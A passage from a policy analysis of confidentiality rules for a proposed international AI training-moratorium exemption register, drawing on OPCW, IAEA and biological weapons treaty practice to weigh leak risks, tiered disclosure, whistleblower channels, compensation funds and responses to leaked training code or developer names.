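The contents of the declaration would also have to change. A chemical declaration can leave the process diagrams at the plant, but a treaty that combined MIRI's training report with the OPCW's distribution list would send the training code to everyone on that list.

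Under the nuclear model, the agency would examine the whole file and give a board only its conclusion, such as that the medical run had stayed within its exemption. This allows the most thorough inspection with the least disclosure. The agency could base its finding on code and data that no government would agree to circulate, and a leaked report that a project had complied would hurt nobody.

The board would have to trust the agency's method, which is a greater problem for AI than for uranium because the technical checks are much newer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a partial remedy for monitoring how people use models. One country would write an automatic checker and the other would run it, and the checker could return only "permitted" or "not permitted". The first country would trust the method because it had written it. Something similar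 might work for training code, but the inspected country would want to be sure that the checker could not return anything more.

Timing is another weakness. The IAEA's Board considered the safeguards report for 2025 in June 2026. On that schedule, governments would not read about a run that ended on 29 May until more than a year later, when hospitals might already be using the model. A conclusion about exemptions would be much more useful if governments received it before the developer released the model.

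The tiers in the table borrow from all three designs. Every government would receive a short declaration, as in the chemical model, and conclusions about the code, data and tests, as in the nuclear model. After a violation, governments would also receive the evidence, as in the web draft, though a treaty should limit this to what bears on the violation. This combination still relies on inspectors for everything in the site tier, and many people would be able to read the information in the party tier.

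### How the risk grows with the number of governments

If each of N governments has a chance p of leaking a document in a given year, and each leaks or keeps quiet independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each government has a chance p of leaking the secret, the chance that all N governments keep it is (1 − p)ᴺ. With an assumed p of 1%, the chance of at least one leak is about 2% for two governments, 30% for 35 and 86% for 193. The other columns show how much these figures change with p.

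| Audience | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 governments, as in the Scher draft | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| 15, the web draft's Council | 1.5% | 14% | 54% |
| 35, the IAEA Board | 3% | 30% | 83% |
| 193, the OPCW's membership | 18% | 86% | Over 99.9% |

Nobody knows the value of p. Leaks to the press are easy to count but hard to trace, and leaks to an intelligence service may never be discovered. Iran obtained agency papers between 2004 and 2006, and this became public only because Israel stole an archive years later. p must also vary with the document, since more people would want the medical model's code than its start date. It may even depend on N, because an official can expect to stay hidden among 193 governments but would quickly be suspected if there were only two.

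It is also doubtful that governments would leak independently of one another. If they all read the entry on one website, a single break-in exposes every copy, and adding readers adds little to that risk. Allies share documents, and a crisis can give several governments a reason to leak in the same week. For 35 governments with a 1% chance each, the chance of at least one leak could be anywhere from 1%, if they always leak together, to 35%, if no two ever do. The 30% in the table is near the top of that range. For 193 governments, the range is 1% to 100%.

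The formula also leaves out the secretariat. If its staff also have a 1% chance of leaking a document each year, that risk applies even to documents that no government receives. The IAEA's figure is too low in practice, because governments outside the Board also receive its papers.

So a treaty's designers cannot use the arithmetic to decide how many readers to allow, but it does show why the party tier should contain only facts whose disclosure the developer could survive. With 193 readers, the designers should assume that the medical project's chips, dates and address will eventually leak, unless they believe p is very small. They could reasonably accept a leak of an address that the developer no longer uses by then, but not a leak of the weights.

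### Too few developers to hide among

The OPCW's practice of filing plant information under a code works because there are many chemical plants. According to an estimate that MIRI cites, developers had trained only about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. A moratorium would leave far fewer large projects in progress.

Suppose the agency grants 12 exemptions in a year and publishes them with numbers instead of names. Five are medical, two of those are in Europe, and only one of the two starts in March. A reader who knows the purpose, region and month can identify that project without seeing the developer's name. The reader would need even fewer details if the developer had advertised for engineers or announced a partnership with a chip supplier.

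People in the field would hardly need the register. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers in total. Many of their names are public because companies list contributors when they announce a model. DeepSeek-V3's list has 199 names, and the list for Google's Gemini 1.5 has 1,135. The group that matters most may be much smaller. David Luan, who led an AI research laboratory at Amazon, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a very large budget.

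The register should name the developer but leave out details that would hurt it. Anonymous entries would lead people to guess, and a wrong guess could damage a company that had nothing to do with the run. Anonymity would also make it harder for the public to notice if one company, or one government's favourites, received most of the exemptions.

Totals can also reveal details of individual runs when they cover only a few. The agency could refuse to publish any total based on fewer than, say, five runs, as statistical offices often do to protect individual firms. With 12 exemptions a year, it could then publish a worldwide total and perhaps one for medicine, but almost no totals for individual countries.

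### Secrets that work as soon as someone copies them

A model's weights are the finished product, so a thief can use them as soon as the copying ends. By contrast, a rival who steals the thiodiglycol plant's process diagrams still needs a plant, and someone with stolen centrifuge drawings still has to build the centrifuges and find uranium.

The medical model's 140 gigabytes would fit in the memory of two H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each. MIRI's drafts let people own up to 16 such chips without monitoring. A thief could run the model on legal, unmonitored hardware and modify it with up to 10²² FLOP of further training without having to report it. None of the exemption's conditions would then have any effect. A leak would hurt the moratorium as well as the developer, which is the strongest reason to keep the weights out of the agency's own files.

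A leaked training method could do more lasting harm. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. If the medical project's code revealed another improvement of that size, a model that would have taken 16 H100s about two years to train would take them just over three months. Every limit in the moratorium would then be too high, including for countries that had not joined.

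Originator control is poorly suited to this danger. The OPCW can release information about a country if that country's government agrees, because that government is usually the one with something to lose. A developer and its government might be happy to publish an efficient training method, perhaps for scientific credit, while everyone else bore the risk. Scher and colleagues point to the American "born secret" doctrine, under which certain nuclear information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever discovers it. An exemption register would need a similar rule for dangerous methods. The originating government could insist on secrecy but could not authorize release on its own.

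### How long to keep the secrets

OPCW classification lasts indefinitely unless the supplying government sets an end date, but many AI secrets have a much shorter useful life. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a developer could match the medical model after one year with 10²⁴ FLOP, too little to require an exemption. A technique that halved the computation needed for training would put its owner less than eight months ahead.

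However, a moratorium might make training methods go out of date more slowly. MIRI's drafts also restrict research into more efficient training, and the better those restrictions worked, the longer an old method would stay ahead of others' methods. The code might then need protection for as long as the moratorium lasted. Patients' records would need protection for longer, because a diagnosis can embarrass someone for life.

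A single period for the whole file would therefore be too long for some items and too short for others. The register could give each item its own date when the developer submits it:

| Information | When protection could end |
|---|---|
| Chips and dates | When the run is over |
| Location | When the weights have left the site |
| Exact compute | After two years |
| Code and weights | After a review, and not while they could help someone evade the moratorium |
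| Patients' records | Never |

The two-year period is a guess based on how fast the field has moved. The dates should take effect automatically unless the government asks for an extension and gives a reason. The OPCW does not treat silence as consent to declassify, and the IAEA fell far behind its own two-year rule for Board papers.

Early expiry would also reduce the risk of leaks. If each of 193 governments has the assumed 1% yearly chance of leaking a secret, one that matters for only three months has about a 38% chance of leaking in that time, compared with 86% for one that matters for a year. Even if only two governments held the secret, it would have an 18% chance of leaking within ten years.

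### The biological weapons protocol

Negotiators have tried to reuse the chemical confidentiality rules before. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no inspectorate, and in the 1990s its members began drafting a protocol to create one. *Article IV: Confidentiality Provisions* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) compared the draft's confidentiality rules with those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. By then the text was nearly settled, with only ten passages still in square brackets to mark disagreement.

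Biotechnology resembles AI in that the same equipment can serve medicine or weapons, and much of a company's value lies in knowledge that is easy to carry away. Pearson and Sims note that the nuclear test ban treaty needed fewer confidentiality provisions because it does not monitor technology with both civilian and military uses.

The drafters kept the general pattern of the chemical rules but tightened many of them.

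| Subject | Chemical rules | Draft biological protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Starting work | Secretariat may handle confidential information from the outset | No handling until the member governments have approved the confidentiality regime |
| Staff secrecy agreements | Employment plus five years | No time limit |
| Access by outside experts | Secretariat notifies the government concerned | Government must consent |
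| Release by consent | Consent of the state the information refers to | Consent of that state and of the state that supplied it |
| Staff articles and speeches | General media policy | Director-General's approval for anything related to the organisation's work |

Pearson and Sims thought several of these changes would hamper the organisation. It was meant to be small and to borrow specialists when it investigated a suspected attack, but a government under investigation could have kept those specialists from seeing its confidential information. They also warned that the limits on staff articles and speeches might make people see it as "a secretive organization" whose benefits few understood.

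An exemption register would run into the same problems, probably sooner. If its agency could not handle confidential files until governments had agreed on every rule, including how to label them, it could not read the medical project's application, and the developer would have to wait. The agency would also need outside specialists, since few people understand large training runs and most of them work for developers. The applicant's government should be able to object to a specialist who works for a direct competitor, but it should not be able to veto any specialist it likes, because that would let it choose its own examiners.

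The draft was more open than the chemical annex about sharing information with governments. It listed the documents that every party could expect, including reports on visits and investigations, although negotiators had not settled whether the organisation would first remove confidential material. Pearson and Sims called the list a useful improvement. A moratorium treaty could likewise specify who would read each item in an exemption file, so that governments would know this before applying for an exemption.

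In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, arguing among other things that it would put confidential business information at risk, and the negotiations collapsed. The United States also doubted that inspections would catch a government hiding a weapons programme, so stricter confidentiality rules alone might not have changed its position.

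## Rules for leaks from an AI exemption register

Tiers limit how many people can leak a secret, but they don't determine what should happen after a leak. The two MIRI drafts contain little about this. Under both, the agency is to maintain "robust security practices", but in their articles on declared runs and confidential reports, the only leak with a stated consequence is the exposure of a whistleblower's identity. A fuller set of rules has to draw on the drafts, OPCW practice and a good deal of inference.

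| Measure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Log of everyone who receives a file; numbered copies | OPCW rules |
| Copies with small differences for each recipient | Inference |
| Protected channel for reporting treaty violations | MIRI's drafts and other published proposals |
| Protected channel for disputing the agency's own findings | Inference |
| Investigator independent of the agency's head | Inference |
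| Suspension of data sharing | Inference |
| Compensation fund | Inference |
| Emergency change to the training limits | MIRI's drafts; using it after a leak is an inference |

### Employees who disagree with the agency

Suppose an inspector thinks the medical model could help someone design a poison, and the agency clears it anyway. If nobody inside the agency will listen, the inspector may go to a newspaper, as the Douma leaks suggest. The best way to prevent such a leak is to give the inspector somewhere else to take the objection.

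Article X of both MIRI drafts protects people who, in good faith, give the agency or a government credible information about a treaty violation or another serious risk of human extinction. Governments may not dismiss, prosecute or harass them or their families, and must offer them asylum. A secrecy agreement cannot stop them from reporting. Scher and colleagues note that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor IAEA safeguards would protect an informant from government retaliation.

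Other proposals deal with how to report safely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls for reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and estimates that a whistleblower programme could be ready in under a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers having every employee of a developer visit the verifier for the same length of time, so that the developer could not tell who had reported something. It says this may be impractical for companies with around 100,000 employees.

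These clauses work well for an engineer who knows about a hidden training run, but less well for an inspector who thinks the agency is wrong, because the agency would run the reporting channel itself. The inspector could go to a government instead, but an inspector could also abuse that option by handing the medical project's file to a rival government, claiming to have acted in good faith, and arguing that the secrecy agreement was void. Enforcement is also weak in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The Executive Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding that it had punished a whistleblower.

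A small review panel outside the Director-General's control would be a better place for such complaints. Its members would have clearance to read the whole file, so the inspector could show them the test results without committing a breach. The panel would decide whether governments should know about the disagreement, without having to decide who was right about the poison. If governments should know, the panel would attach a short summary to the agency's conclusion.

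If the inspector leaked the results anyway, the agency should first preserve the access logs and cut off the inspector's access to the file. The panel should then appoint the investigator, because the Director-General may be the person the inspector was complaining about. The OPCW has a partial safeguard. Its internal oversight office, which is separate from the staff who run the confidentiality system, audits that system, but the Director-General still directs breach investigations.

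The developer would need compensation for a proven leak, and an inspector whom the agency wrongly accused of leaking should be able to claim damages through an employment tribunal.

An inspector about to lose a job could use the channel to file a complaint first and call the dismissal retaliation, and every complaint would add readers to a sensitive file. Paying for reports would make both problems worse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites the American financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that their tips help to produce. A similar reward might help to expose a secret data centre, although Scher and colleagues warn that governments may see it as paying citizens to defect. But it would also give the agency's own inspectors a reason to report violations that didn't happen.

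### Member governments

The OPCW already records which governments receive its more sensitive documents and how many copies it makes. An exemption register could also give each government a slightly different wording of each entry. If the register's agency varied eight phrases, with two wordings for each, it could produce 256 versions, enough for 193 governments. It could then tell from a leaked copy which government had received it. The facts would have to stay identical, since governments need them to check compliance.

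Marked copies would catch careless leakers more often than careful ones. An official who told a journalist only that the medical project had 1,000 H100s would reveal none of the marked phrases. Two governments could also find the differences by comparing their copies. Even when a mark shows which copy leaked, it doesn't show who leaked it. If Germany's copy appeared online, a German official might have leaked it, or a foreign intelligence service might have stolen it from Berlin.

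The agency should therefore begin by asking the government for the names of everyone who received the document, as the OPCW can. The timetable in Article XI of the MIRI drafts would suit this request. It gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint about how it is carrying out the treaty and five days to explain itself. The independent investigator would take over if the explanation was inadequate.

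Meanwhile, the agency could stop sending that government new details about exempted runs. It should keep sending its conclusions about compliance, because a government that cannot tell whether its rivals are obeying the treaty may stop obeying it. The suspension should end on a fixed date unless the investigator finds evidence that justifies extending it. Otherwise, a government could use an unproven allegation to cut a rival off from these details for years.

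Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the agency may not withhold any information from the United States or China, so it could not impose such a suspension on the two countries where it would matter most. Smaller countries could still lose access after a leak, and this unequal treatment would be hard to defend to everyone except the two largest AI powers.

A government with something to hide could also allege a leak and refuse to admit inspectors until the agency had dealt with it. Under OPCW policy, procedures for protecting secrets during inspections must not impede or delay verification. An exemption register should apply the same principle to allegations of leaks. The agency would replace any inspector under suspicion, but inspections would continue, and a government that turned inspectors away would get no compensation until it let them back in. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues,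 a government would have a further reason not to bar inspectors, because its own developers' new projects would need their approval.

If the investigator confirmed that a government was responsible, that government should pay the developer for the harm. Article XI does not provide for this. The Executive Council may impose extra monitoring, make a government give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend action that could include military force. Most of these are far too severe for a leaked address.

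### Outside intruders

A central store of exemption files gives thieves another place to attack, because the developer still has its own copy. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance each year of breaking into the medical project's data centre, and a separate 5% chance of breaking into the agency. Giving the agency a copy of the code raises the yearly chance of theft from 5% to almost 10%. If the agency holds code from 12 exempted developers, one successful attack could expose all of it, so attackers would have reason to try harder there than at any single developer.

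AI could make such attacks easier. Scher and colleagues list wide-scale cyberattacks among its possible misuses, and the British government's AI Security Institute tests how well new models can carry them out. An intelligence service could have skilled people run a capable model for months to find a way in.

These tools would remain available under a moratorium, since both MIRI drafts let people keep using existing models. The agency could also use the tools to look for weaknesses in its own systems.

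The most reliable protection is for the register to hold less information, leaving code, data and weights at the data centre. The information it does hold could be protected as the OPCW policy requires, with individual log-ins and separate storage for different users' files. MIRI's summary also proposes that the agency coordinate "fit-for-purpose" security standards at monitored data centres. These could protect the material in the site tier, but negotiators would still have to decide which attackers the standards should be able to stop.

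After a break-in, the agency should disconnect the affected system and warn the governments concerned within a day, even if it doesn't know who was responsible. Identifying an intruder can take a long time, and a developer that had to wait would lose days in which it could have moved its weights or changed its passwords.

Outside technical specialists should investigate leaks, because the agency's security staff would be judging their own work. The host country's police could pursue any crime. A developer harmed by a leak would usually have to rely on a compensation fund, since it could hardly sue an unidentified hacker or a foreign intelligence service.

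Governments cannot look up exemptions while the register is disconnected, so an intruder might set off an alarm on purpose to hide an illegal run. The agency should keep a second copy of the party-tier entries on a separate system, and leave out any information that would seriously harm a developer if it leaked.

### Developers who obtain the agency's assessment

The agency would write down its doubts about each project, the questions it planned to ask and the records it wanted to see. A dishonest developer who obtained those notes could prepare answers and alter the records before the agency saw them, much as Iranian officials apparently did with IAEA papers. Such a leak would benefit the developer or its government and harm other governments, which might accept a false conclusion.

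Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would hardly need such a leak, because each would receive the agency's assessments of its own developers and could warn them before an inspection. The treaty should withhold these assessments from the developers' own government, at least until the inspection is over.

An exemption register would also need to change the OPCW rule that gives governments 30 days' notice before a staff member can read their confidential information. The notice lets governments object to someone they distrust, but it also tells them whom to bribe or threaten. The register could instead tell governments which staff are eligible to work on their files, but not who would assess a particular project.

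Random checks offer better protection than secrecy. If the agency randomly picks which training steps to recheck only after the developer has sealed its records, no list exists beforehand for anyone to steal.

If the agency discovered that the medical project's developer had seen its questions, it should change them and inspect early, before telling the developer what it knew. OPCW policy would prevent this delay in notification, because the Director-General should immediately notify any government involved in a suspected breach. The register's rules could allow a delay of perhaps two weeks if the independent investigator agreed in writing. Without a time limit, the agency could use the delay to hide its embarrassment, or keep an innocent developer under suspicion with no chance to respond.

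The other governments would need a new inspection more than money. The agency should withdraw any conclusion it reached after the leak, tell those governments it has done so, and then repeat the checks with different staff. The developer should lose its exemption if it sought out the assessment or used it to mislead inspectors, but should keep the exemption if the notes arrived unrequested and it reported them at once.

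### Who pays

Developers would have more to lose from a leak than most chemical companies, so an exemption treaty should not simply copy the clause that frees the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff.

A fund could compensate a developer whenever the investigator finds that a leak came from the register, whether or not anyone was at fault. Exempted developers could pay for the fund through an annual fee. If each developer had a 5% chance of a serious leak in a given year, and the fund paid up to $20 million per leak, payouts would average at most $1 million per developer a year. An annual fee of $1 million each would therefore cover the payouts over many years.

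One break-in at the agency could produce 12 claims at once. The fund would owe $240 million, equal to 20 years of fees. The member governments would have to guarantee the shortfall, which would give them a financial reason to keep code out of the agency's central store.

A fund would also attract fraudulent claims. A developer whose project was failing might leak its own code and blame the agency. Capping payments below the code's development cost would make this less tempting, but honest developers would then recover only part of their losses. The code would also be difficult to value, since most experts who could do it work for competitors.

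### A leak of training code

Suppose the treaty follows the draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, so the agency holds a copy of the medical project's code. On 10 April, almost halfway through the run, someone posts it online. The agency can ask websites to remove it but cannot recover the copies people have already made. Telling every government about the leak would alert those that hadn't noticed it.

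The agency would first have to find out whether the code revealed a more efficient way to train models. If it did, the Director-General could lower the training limits immediately. Both MIRI drafts allow this when inaction would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. If the method cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, as the transformer is estimated to have done, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 1.4×10²³ FLOP to rule out the same models.

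A proportional cut in the reporting threshold would affect many harmless projects. A university with 16 H100s, for example, could train for only about a day without reporting the run, instead of a week. The cut also would not stop countries outside the treaty from using the new method.

The medical project's developer might get a remedy that ordinary owners of trade secrets lack. If inspectors check code before a run, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, they could look for the stolen code in a competitor's run and withhold approval until the competitor explained where it came from. This would help only against larger runs, and it could delay a company that had discovered the same method independently. Inspectors would also need a reference copy of the stolen code, and that copy would need protection too.

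The exemption should normally continue after a leak. Ending it would not make the code secret again, and it would give competitors a new reason to steal, since anyone who leaked a rival's code could shut down that project. The agency should end the exemption if the developer leaked the code itself, or if outside readers find that the code does something the exemption doesn't allow.

The agency might also need to pause the run for a few days if the thief could have reached the data centre too. MIRI's drafts allow a pause only on grounds concerning the model's capabilities and behaviour, so the treaty would need to add suspected theft of the weights as a ground.

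### A leak of a developer's name

A developer's name would be public once the developer had an exemption, but the register could keep the name in the party tier while the application was pending. An official in a member government could break that confidentiality by, for example, telling a newspaper in February that a hospital consortium has applied to train the medical model.

The consortium might face awkward questions from its staff or investors, and competitors would learn of its plans a few weeks early. But the leak would not help anyone copy the model or evade the moratorium. The agency should confirm the name within a day and publish the one-line description of the project's purpose that it would have released anyway. If the agency refused to comment, people might suspect that the consortium was planning an illegal run.

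The application should proceed as it would have without the leak. If publicity were grounds for rejection, any government could block a foreign project by leaking its application to the press. Compensation would be appropriate only if the consortium could show a specific loss, such as a supplier raising its prices after reading the story.

The investigator should still check the access log and ask the governments listed in it for an explanation, because an official who leaks a name may later leak an address. But a full investigation of 193 governments would be out of proportion to the harm, and could reveal the rest of the file to more people.

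If the agency confirms whatever reaches the newspapers, officials can use leaks to decide what becomes public. The agency should therefore confirm only facts it already planned to publish. If the official had leaked the data centre's address, confirming it would help a thief, so the agency should say nothing and help the consortium strengthen its security before the run starts.
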